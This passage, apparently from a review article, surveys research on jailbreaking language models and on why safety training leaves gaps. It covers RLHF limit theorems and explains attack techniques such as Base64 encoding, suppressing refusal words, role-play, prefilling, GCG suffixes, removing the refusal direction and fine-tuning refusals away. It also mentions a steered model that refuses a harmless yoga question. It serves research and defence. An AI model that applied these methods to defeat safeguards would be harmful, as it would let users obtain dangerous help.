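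Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft also saw their attacker narrow to a few framings during joint training (*Learning to Attack and Defend*, 2026). They tried two methods that keep the choice of tokens more random. One helped slightly but was hard to tune. The other left the dominant strategy in place, because an attacker can vary its wording without changing its strategy. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly, much as Beutel and colleagues rewarded new styles.

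Even so, small models can become strong attackers. The best one that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained has 14 billion parameters and holds conversations of up to five turns. It succeeded on about 90% of requests against GPT-4.1, its training target, and on 82% to 93% against three open models it had not trained against. Models that had only had their refusal training removed succeeded on just 11% to 55%, so a strong attacker needs more than a willingness to attack.

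A weak attacker is also less useful for training a defender. When both models started untrained, the defender quickly dominated, because deflecting clumsy attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker alone first. A defender then trained against the 14-billion-parameter attacker became more resistant than one trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, which fits OpenAI's decision to start from its strongest model.

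The studies disagree about how good the resulting defenders are. Liu and colleagues report that self-play cut the success rate of a set of well-known jailbreaks against Qwen2.5-7B from 39% to 22%, and that the model still answered 96% of harmless questions that sound alarming. For the same method and base model, Bullwinkel and colleagues list a 37% attack success rate and 83% of harmless questions answered, figures taken from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025). That paper introduced a competing method, with separate attacker and defender models and a judge that compares pairs of replies, which scored 10% and 81% on the same measures. The competing method trains only on attacks that people can read, which excludes GCG suffixes.

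## What theory says about unsafe replies after safety training

In the academic studies of self-play, training made models harder to attack, but some attacks still succeeded. Some theorists argue that no training of this kind could stop every attack. Their arguments usually start from the quantity that RLHF maximizes.

### The best policy RLHF could produce

For each prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π with the highest value of

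average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average covers replies y drawn from π, r is the reward model's score, and π₀ is the base model, which here means the model as it was before RLHF. The KL penalty, with weight β, keeps the policy close to π₀ so that it doesn't lose its general abilities. This is the same trade-off that the attacker models faced in the previous section, and it has the same kind of solution. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, state it as

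π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerators for all possible replies, makes the probabilities add up to one.

The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so the optimal policy can still give every reply that the base model could give. If a policy gave an unsafe reply a probability of exactly zero, raising that probability to a tiny value ε would lose reward proportional to ε but reduce the penalty by roughly β · ε · log(1/ε). For a small enough ε, the reduction is larger than the loss. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, therefore blame the penalty for preserving the base model's harmful replies, though they accept that training can push the probabilities of those replies close to zero.

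Suppose the base model has two possible replies to a prompt, a safe one with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the unsafe reply by exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the safe reply's reward minus the unsafe reply's.

| Reward gap | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000045 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.0067 | 0.002 |
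| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| −0.1 | 2.7 | 0.40 |

With a gap of 1, the probability of the unsafe reply is close to zero. If an unusual wording of the same request shrinks the gap to 0.1, the unsafe reply becomes more than 7,000 times as likely. A prompt can also make the unsafe reply more likely under the base model, but that has much less effect in this example. Raising the base probability from 0.2 to 0.9 while the gap stays at 1 gives a final probability of only 0.0004.

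Real training does not reach this optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three common training algorithms with it, using a 7-billion-parameter model and prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. At the same distance from the base model, all three gave clearly lower reward than the optimum. Sampling many replies and keeping the one with the highest reward came close, but at the largest distances this took almost 10,000 samples per prompt.

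### Prompts on which the reward or the policy is wrong

The main danger therefore comes from prompts where the reward gap between safe and unsafe replies is small, or where the policy doesn't reflect that gap. The reward model may overrate an unsafe reply, or it may score the replies correctly while the policy hasn't learned to prefer the safe one on such prompts.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage from an error e in the reward depends on exp(e/β). With β at 0.1, overrating the unsafe reply by 0.5 multiplies its odds by about 148. Halving β would suppress correctly scored unsafe replies much further, but the same error would then multiply the odds by about 22,000. Averaging several reward models cancels their independent errors but not their shared ones, and models built from the same base model often share errors. Human comparisons also record only which reply is better,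 so a reward model can fit all of them and still get the size of the gap wrong.

The formula does not describe a policy that generalizes badly, because it treats each prompt separately and assumes that training finds the optimum for all of them. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that RLHF can learn policies that generalize from limited feedback, provided the training data cover the relevant features well and the reward is a linear function of those features. But the paper warns that relying on this result in safety-critical settings could lead developers to underestimate errors. Attackers also have a strong reason to look for prompts that the training data don't cover.

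Training on averages adds to the problem. If one training prompt in a million is of a certain kind and the model fails on every prompt of that kind, its average failure rate rises by only 0.0001 percentage points. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of methods that limit only the expected cost of replies, because an average can hide rare catastrophes. Its method constrains the whole distribution of costs instead. This should help with rare harms that turn up during training, but it can't account for prompts the developer never sampled.

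### Can a long enough prompt bring out any behaviour?

The best-known limit theorem comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

The weight α may be tiny. But a prompt s changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis:

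odds of P₋ after s = α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Suppose a model is a mixture of a rude writer, with a weight of one in a million, and a polite one. If each rude sentence in the prompt is 100 times as likely to come from the rude writer as from the polite one, three such sentences make the odds about even. A fourth makes them 100 to 1 in favor of the rude writer, so the model then almost always writes like that writer.

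The theorem guarantees that a prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough:

n = (1/d) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here d is a lower bound on the average evidence per sentence, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. ε is how far the model's average behaviour score may remain above the limit set for P₋. For the rude writer, d is log 100, or 4.6, and an ε of 0.1 gives a length of about four sentences. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making the behaviour another million times rarer adds only three sentences.

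Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common protections. If the developer puts safety instructions before the user's prompt, the attack prompt must grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. Choosing the best of n replies adds only log(n)/d sentences to the required attack length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker needs more text than in a single message.

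It is unclear how well real models fit these assumptions. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but the theorem also requires P₋ to behave badly on average after every possible prompt, and to remain distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes. Nobody can extract the two components from a model to check. Wolf and colleagues instead fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-13B-chat to be disagreeable and prompted the original model with the copy's text. They estimated that about three sentences would be enough to change the original model's behavior, which was close to what they observed. Meta's default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

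This is decent evidence that the mechanism exists for attitudes. The experiment tested two behaviours, disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, and the theorem concerns only the next sentence the model writes. The experiment did not test writing several pages of correct technical instructions, which is a different task.

Wolf and colleagues also found that d was about five times smaller for the model before safety training. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. Suppose training lowers α from one in a hundred to one in ten billion and raises d from 1 to 5. With ε at 0.1, the guaranteed length would fall from 8.3 sentences to 5.3, even though the behaviour would be far rarer.

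In a theorem titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", Su and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that a jailbreak exists. They assume that harmful replies remain possible after training and that an attacker can shift the model's distribution of replies some distance towards them by rewording the request. The theorem is weaker than its title suggests, because the bound can fall below zero, and so become uninformative, if training has concentrated the model strongly on very safe distributions.

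Their more modest practical proposal is to measure the KL penalty for harmful prompts against the base model's replies to a safer version of the prompt, which lowers the starting probability of unsafe replies. On the HarmBench benchmark, the average success rate of 11 kinds of test, including GCG, PAIR and TAP, fell from 42% to 37%. The general helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6 out of 10.

### Does reinforcement learning only redistribute behaviour?

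*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses its abilities but leaves the abilities in place. The RLHF optimum fits this description, since it only reweights replies the base model could already give.

The safety argument takes its premise from studies of reinforcement learning for reasoning, which suggest that training mostly makes a model use patterns from pretraining more reliably. Those studies tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, but the safety argument requires that it doesn't remove them.

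Shida and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with combinations of known jailbreak techniques. One technique alone had a success rate of 14.3%, and a combination of three had 71.4%. They used 70 prompts, but these rates correspond to one and five of seven harm categories, so the sample is effectively very small. One pair of techniques did as well as all three. The harmful answers show that the model still had the relevant abilities, but more training might have removed those abilities or taught the model to refuse these combinations too.

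Fine-tuning provides better evidence for the redistribution argument. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which further training on harmless data weakened a model's refusals. If the new data contain no dangerous information and the model then gives a correct dangerous answer, the information must have survived safety training. This supports the argument for the training methods those studies used but doesn't prove it for every method.

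### Newer theorems, and a way around one of them

According to *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026), the training signal at each token of a reply depends on how much the choice of that token changes the expected harm of the complete reply, given the tokens so far. If the first two tokens settle whether a reply will be harmful, the expected harm no longer changes after them, and the harm term gives no training signal from the third token onwards. Later positions then stay close to the base model. An attacker who gets the model past its usual refusal would face something like the model before safety training, which would help explain why GCG can succeed by targeting a compliant opening.

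In real replies, a compliant opening doesn't determine whether the rest will be harmful. The argument that later tokens don't change because they get no training signal also assumes that each position has its own parameters. A real model uses the same network at every position, so training on the first tokens can change the later ones.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Once a reply begins as a refusal, the base model already tends to continue refusing, so training has little to correct at later positions.

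Young also shows that the problem depends on the training objective. Developers can add a penalty for failing to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. At positions where the ordinary objective gives no signal, this raises the best policy's log-odds of recovering by an amount that depends on the penalty. If the base model would recover 1% of the time, adding 5 to the log-odds raises this to 60%. The guarantee covers only the kinds of opening used in training, and recovering at more positions moves the model further from the base model.

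In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) study small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. They define "refusal-escape directions" as changes that move the model from refusing towards answering without altering how it interprets the harmful request. Eliminating all such directions would require parts of the network to cancel one another's effects exactly while still supporting useful answers to harmless requests. Under the paper's assumptions, this creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

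That result applies to continuous changes, but an attacker who types text can only choose real tokens. The earlier experiments with mixtures of tokens showed how much less effective an attack can become when the mixtures are converted to real tokens. Even if a direction exists, its effect may be too small to turn a refusal into an answer.

### From possible to findable

Having a non-zero probability is a very weak property, because softmax never outputs zero. Even a model that has never seen a particular 20-digit number gives it some probability, perhaps about 10⁻²⁰. At a billion attempts a second, guessing it would take around 3,000 years. Conversely, software that discards unlikely tokens can reduce a reply's probability to exactly zero for one prompt even though another prompt makes the same reply likely.

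Su and colleagues point out that if harmful replies have a total probability of p, an attacker needs about 1/p calls to get one. In the two-reply example, the attacker needs about 88,000 calls when the reward gap is 1 and 12 when it is 0.1. An attacker therefore gains far more from finding a better prompt than from repeating a bad one, but the RLHF formula doesn't show how hard the better prompt is to find.

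A claim that some prompt produces an unsafe reply is also easy to satisfy if the prompt may contain anything. A user can paste a forbidden text into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, but learns nothing from the reply. OpenAI's checks for GPT-Red rejected jailbreaks of this kind. For dangerous information, the useful question is whether the model can be made to give information that the attacker didn't include in the prompt.

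Wolf and colleagues partly show that their prompts can be found. Under an extra assumption about how much the evidence varies between sentences, they prove that most sufficiently long texts sampled from P₋ will work as prompts. With their estimates for disagreeableness, about seven sentences are enough for at least 90% of samples to succeed. But the attacker needs a source of such text, and Wolf and colleagues used a fine-tuned copy of the target. An attacker who can make a badly behaved copy has little need to jailbreak the original. Against a closed model, the attacker would have to write the text or take it from another model, and that text might work less well.

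The theorems also don't explain the large differences between models. PAIR succeeded on most requests for Vicuna-13B and on none for Claude 2. Both models give non-zero probability to harmful replies, so that fact alone can't distinguish them, and attack experiments are needed to do so.

Developers would ideally have the opposite kind of theorem, one proving that every attack requires at least a certain amount of effort. Cryptography relies on this idea, since an attacker can guess any key in principle but not in a realistic time. Of the papers discussed here, only Young's offers something similar, a minimum length for the harmful opening an attacker must supply to suppress recovery. This result applies only to an ideally trained model and to openings like those in its training.

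### Filters and missing knowledge

The theorems about training cover only the model, but a deployed system may also have filters that check prompts and replies. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 8% of the time and the filter independently misses 1% of those replies, the user receives a harmful reply 0.08% of the time. The two failure rates may not be independent, however, because an attacker can look for prompts that defeat both the model and the filter. A filter can also reduce the probability of a particular output to exactly zero, for example by blocking every reply that contains a certain word.

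Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that filters have limits too. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they construct models for which any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model fails to distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. An attacker hides the harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. A second theorem constructs a model, together with a definition of harm, for which no efficient filter can recognize the harmful outputs.

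These results concern what can exist, and the paper describes its models' behavior as contrived. The results mean that outside filters can't be guaranteed to work for every model, but they don't show that a particular filter fails on a particular model or that an attacker could find the necessary prompts for an ordinary model.

Removing knowledge lowers the other factor in the RLHF formula, the unsafe reply's base probability. If the unsafe reply in the two-reply example had a base probability of 10⁻¹² instead of 0.2, the model would almost never produce it, even if an unusual prompt reduced the reward gap to zero. The attacker would need a prompt that supplied the missing information or let the model work it out.

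Li and colleagues tested how easily a model can work out a forbidden answer. They invented a world of drugs and outcomes and trained 135-million-parameter models on text about it. The models were allowed to say what a drug does, including its dangerous side effects, but not to name a drug that would cause a given harm. The researchers then tried to force forbidden answers by writing the start of the reply and, separately, by fine-tuning the models on harmless data.

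| Pretraining data | Success when attackers start the reply | Success after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| All mentions of unsafe outcomes removed | Near zero | Near zero | 53.9% |
| Forbidden statements removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

In the first case, the models had learned from the permitted descriptions of side effects which drugs cause harm, and could reverse the relation. Removing those descriptions as well nearly stopped the attacks but made the models much less useful. In the third case, Li and colleagues inserted short verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" throughout the training text, which gave the best balance between safety and usefulness.

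This artificial world is a hard case for data removal because every forbidden answer is a permitted fact in reverse. Some dangerous knowledge may be easier to separate from useful knowledge, and researchers have begun filtering material on biological risks out of pretraining data. A model with web search could still look up what its training left out. Data removal also does little against prompt injection, where the attacker often needs only the model's ability to follow instructions, which the developer has to keep.

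## Experiments on why safety training leaves gaps

The theorems don't explain why some attacks work and others fail. Researchers have tested several explanations, at first by varying the prompts they sent to commercial models and later by examining the internals of open ones.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two early explanations for these gaps. The first is competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims sometimes conflict. An attacker can exploit the conflict with a prompt that the model can't refuse without also disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider variety of text than safety training does, so the model may understand a request written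 in a form that never appeared in its safety training.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompting methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were then current commercial models. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming and labelled the replies by hand.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tests for competing objectives by comparing attacks with altered versions that should be less effective. One attack told GPT-4 to open its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. It succeeded on 22% of requests, but on only 6% when the required opening was "Hello!" Another attack forbade the words that refusals usually contain. It succeeded on 25% of requests, but on none when the rules encouraged apologies instead. There were only 32 requests, so the first difference is seven successes against two, which could be chance. The second difference is better evidence,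 at eight successes against none.

To test mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, an encoding that programs use to send data as plain characters, and asked for replies in the same form. This succeeded on 34% of requests for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude, but only 3% for the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand the input. They concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, and that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. The most successful role-play prompt, however, worked better on the less capable model, succeeding on 97% of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% for GPT-4.

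The Base64 results also suggest that unfamiliar input is only part of the explanation. When Wei and colleagues encoded the request but not the reply, the attack on GPT-4 succeeded for just 9% of requests. They took this as a sign that the beginning of the model's reply helps determine whether it refuses.

Prompts that combined several techniques worked best, with success rates of up to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. They did about as well on 317 new requests. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack and also refused a harmless request in the same format, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it specifically against role-play. Other methods still worked on it. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack succeeded on each model.

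Wei and colleagues call their evidence indirect because they could not see how the companies had trained these models. Nobody outside OpenAI knew, for example, whether GPT-4's safety training included encoded requests. Shida and colleagues present their later experiment with combined jailbreaks as a test of mismatched generalisation. But a combined prompt can also increase the pressure on the model to be helpful, so its success does not distinguish between the two explanations.

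### Safety training that changes only the first few tokens

Open models allow a more direct test, because anyone can compare their versions from before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B.

Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies with one of two standard refusal phrases. The base versions of Llama and Gemma, which had no safety training, gave far fewer harmful replies when they were forced to start with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the opening of its replies.

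To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues paired each request x with a harmful answer y from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave both versions of a model the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and compared their predictions for token k:

KLₖ = Σ P_safe(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) · log [P_safe(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero wherever safety training left the prediction unchanged. In both model families, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

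Suppose a base model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has begun, finishes it with probability 0.9. The overall probability of a complete harmful answer is then 0.45. If training reduces only the probability of beginning, to 0.001, the overall probability drops to 0.0009 and the model passes ordinary tests. But if an attacker supplies the opening, the model still finishes the answer 90% of the time.

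Anyone who runs an open model can write the opening of its answer, a technique called prefilling, and some commercial interfaces have allowed it too. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful reply 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57%. GCG's token-forcing loss exploits the same weakness by optimizing the prompt so that the model writes such an opening itself. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that prefilling still works on a wide range of recent open-weight models.

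Shallow training may also explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens of each reply.

One proposed explanation for these gaps is that the training data has almost no examples of a model beginning a harmful answer and then refusing. People who write example answers don't write them that way. In RLHF, the model learns from its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

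Qi and colleagues' remedy is to write artificial "recovery examples", each with a harmful request, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, half the time with a harmful beginning to the answer and half the time without. They mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers to keep it useful. The attack success rate fell from 42% to 3% with five prefilled tokens, and from 57% to 5% with 40. In a standard comparison of helpfulness, the share of the model's answers preferred over those of an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

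The protection carried over only partly to GCG, whose success rate fell from 66% to 19% on one set of requests and from 37% to 18% on another. The new model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. To address this, Qi and colleagues proposed a training objective that keeps the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rate of harmful replies was 4.6% with this objective, compared with 88.9% with the usual one. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose this objective, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore it.

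### Autoregressive consistency

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* traces shallow training to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of language models to continue whatever they have started writing, whether a refusal or a harmful answer.

This affects how much the model learns at each position. When a model is trained to produce a token to which it already assigns probability p, the upward push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. The push is 0.95 for an unexpected first word of a refusal with p = 0.05, but only 0.01 for a later word with p = 0.99 that the base model would have written anyway. The paper proves that if p is close to one at all later positions, ordinary fine-tuning and direct preference optimization leave those positions almost unchanged.

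Real text is less predictable than the theorem assumes. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rises sharply after the first few positions, then levels off at around 0.5. A push of 0.5 is weaker than one of 0.95 but still substantial. The measurements therefore support a milder version of the argument, in which later tokens still change, but less than early ones.

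If models continue whatever they have begun, harmful text should be able to redirect a reply at any point, even after a long refusal. Shallow training alone does not imply this. To test the prediction, the researchers cut off a refusal at a random position, inserted the beginning of a harmful answer and let the model continue.

The experiment compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat after further training. The table shows the range of success rates as the harmful text grew from 25 to 100 tokens.

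| Further training | Harmful text inserted into a refusal | Harmful text at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 77–86% | 75–84% |
| Recovery after a harmful start, as in Qi and colleagues | 18–34% | 4–21% |
| Recovery after an insertion | 3–6% | 7–21% |

As predicted, a refusal already under way gave the model with ordinary training almost no protection. In the last version, the training algorithm tried 32 random insertion points for each example, picked the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful answer, and trained the model to return to the refusal. The paper says that Qi and colleagues' method transfers poorly to insertions. This slightly overstates the problem, since the method stopped most of them, but training on insertions clearly worked better.

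Both techniques require an attacker to control the reply, so they are mainly useful for studying the mechanism. The insertion-trained model also resisted attacks through the prompt better than the original model did. GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, and PAIR's fell from 7.5% to 1.0%. That comparison left out the version trained to recover from harmful openings, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the insertions.

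### The refusal direction

Other research examines what changes inside a model when it refuses. For each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched the residual streams of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, for a pattern that controls refusal.

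Their method, a difference of means, yields the refusal direction that Ball, Hasrati and colleagues later used to study the transfer of suffixes. They averaged each model's residual stream over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They did this for every layer and for several token positions just before the reply. They then used separate prompts to choose the candidate direction that affected refusal the most and everything else the least.

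A difference between two averages shows only that the model processes the two groups differently. To find out whether the direction affects behaviour, Arditi and colleagues carried out two interventions. In the first, they removed the direction from the residual stream x at every layer and token:

x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ · x)

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of one. Suppose the stream had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 0), r̂ is (1, 0), and removing the direction turns an activation of (6, 3) into (0, 3), so the model can no longer use the first number. With the direction removed, the models stopped refusing most of the 100 harmful requests in a benchmark.

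In the second intervention, Arditi and colleagues added r to the stream while the models processed harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the refusal direction barely affected most tests of general ability. This suggests that refusal in these models depends on a small part of their internal state and is fairly separate from their other abilities. The effect on refusal varied with the model and the system prompt. On the HarmBench benchmark, a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat without the direction complied with 80% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 23% with Meta's default one. For the 70B version, the figures were 63% and 4%. Alibaba's Qwen models complied with about 75% to 84%, with or without a system prompt. Some Llama models must therefore have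 another way to avoid harmful replies, which the system prompt can activate.

Arditi and colleagues also examined how an adversarial suffix works by comparing one that jailbreaks Qwen 1.8B Chat with random suffixes of the same length. The random suffixes left the refusal direction strongly active on harmful requests, while the adversarial suffix reduced its activation to about the level seen on harmless requests. The parts of the model that contribute most to this direction normally draw on the text of the request, but with the adversarial suffix they drew mostly on the suffix instead. This explanation is plausible and fits the later results on transfer, but the experiment covers only one suffix on one small model.

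### Evidence for several directions

A model may have more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to look for others in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Their algorithm adjusts a direction so that removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it changes answers to harmless requests as little as possible.

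In every model they tested, Wollschläger and colleagues found groups of up to five perpendicular directions whose mixtures also controlled refusal. These mixtures form a cone because they use only positive amounts of each direction. But perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. When the researchers removed one direction in the early layers, a perpendicular one often weakened in later layers. They therefore also required that removing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this requirement and still affected refusal, though each new one had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of these together jailbroke the model more often than removing the original difference-of-means direction.

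An optimizer might find directions that influence a model when manipulated directly but that no real prompt affects. To test for this, Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG to search for prompt suffixes that suppress one of the new directions. The suffixes it found jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so an attacker who can only write prompts can still exploit at least one of the extra directions.

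Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as missing information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

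These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In many small chat models, one direction is enough to switch most safety refusals off or on. Other directions can do the same, and this one doesn't account for every kind of refusal.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

Arditi and colleagues point out that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, since it comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the two, finding a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and a refusal direction at the tokens between the request and the reply. Under some jailbreaks, the model still internally represented the request as harmful but no longer refused it.

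*HARC* (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals under three kinds of attack. A well-known role-play jailbreak weakened the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. An attack that disguises requests as computer code weakened both, so the model's internal signals were close to those for harmless prompts. PAIR's prompts pushed the harmfulness signal below zero while the refusal signal stayed active.

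The first two patterns match the 2023 hypotheses quite well. Competing objectives predicts a model that recognises harm but complies anyway, as in the role-play case, and mismatched generalisation predicts one that fails to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form, as with the code. PAIR's prompts are harder to explain, because an active refusal signal should have led to a refusal. In the role-play and PAIR attacks, both signals became strong again during the reply, but by then the model was already complying, which is what autoregressive consistency would predict.

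The strength of the harmfulness signal does not reliably indicate which attacks work. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks weakened the signal in most of the models tested, but the types of jailbreak that weakened it most did not have the highest success rates.

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, fitted a separate direction at each layer to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. In four families of open models, the signal along these directions was near zero in roughly the first eight layers, then rose steadily for harmful prompts while staying flat or fluctuating for harmless ones. A small classifier based on the shape of this curve scored 98.4 out of 100 at detecting jailbreak prompts, compared with 96.9 for the best of four dedicated safety models. These results show that the models contain information about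 harm that becomes easier to read in later layers. Because Mohammad and Bayazıt measured the signal without altering it, they did not establish that the models use this information to decide whether to refuse.

Researchers disagree about whether a model retains information about a request's harmfulness after it is forced to begin its reply by agreeing. For *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal states of Llama-2-7B-Chat at the end of the request. It distinguished harmful from harmless requests with more than 98% accuracy. After a forced opening, its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, and they concluded that the model loses this information. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a monitor on Qwen2.5-1.5B still flagged every harmful prompt after a forced opening, and no harmless ones.

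The two studies used different models, but the design of the probe may matter more. Zhou and colleagues trained their probe at one position and applied it unchanged at later ones. It could fail there even if the information is still present, because the model may represent harm differently once it has started to reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers some support for this view. It inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply into the middle of a harmful answer. The harm signal was easy to read at those tokens, and easier the longer the answer had run, but hard to read at the ordinary words of the answer.

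### How well the fixes work

Each explanation suggests its own remedy, and the results are also evidence about the explanations. Zhou and colleagues trained a better probe that recognizes a harmful request whatever words the reply starts with. They used reinforcement learning to penalize the model for every further token that the probe linked to harm. The table compares this method with two of the earlier remedies, all on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

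| Remedy | Attack most like the training examples | Attack through the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery after a harmful start | Five prefilled tokens: 42% to 3% | GCG: 66% to 19% |
| Recovery after an insertion | 25 inserted tokens: 77% to 3% | GCG: 35% to 2.5% |
| Penalty based on a probe | Forced opening: 27% to 0% | PAIR: 24% to 12% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different requests, and Zhou and colleagues took their starting figure for PAIR from an earlier paper. Within two of the three rows, though, the remedy nearly eliminated the attack it was designed for but left the other substantially effective. If shallow training were the whole problem, a model that can recover from a harmful opening should resist prompt attacks almost as well as it resists prefilling. The attacks that still work may prevent the model from recognising the request as harmful,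 in which case nothing would trigger its recovery.

Other methods try to spread the effect of training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains on human preferences in stages. This reduced the log-probability of tokens 20 to 100 in harmful replies by an average of 9.0 per token, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request and commit to a decision before it answers. Training then has its greatest effect around the decision instead of at the first token. But when the researchers overwrote the decision, the safety of the reply changed with it, so an attacker who can write part of the reply still has an obvious target.

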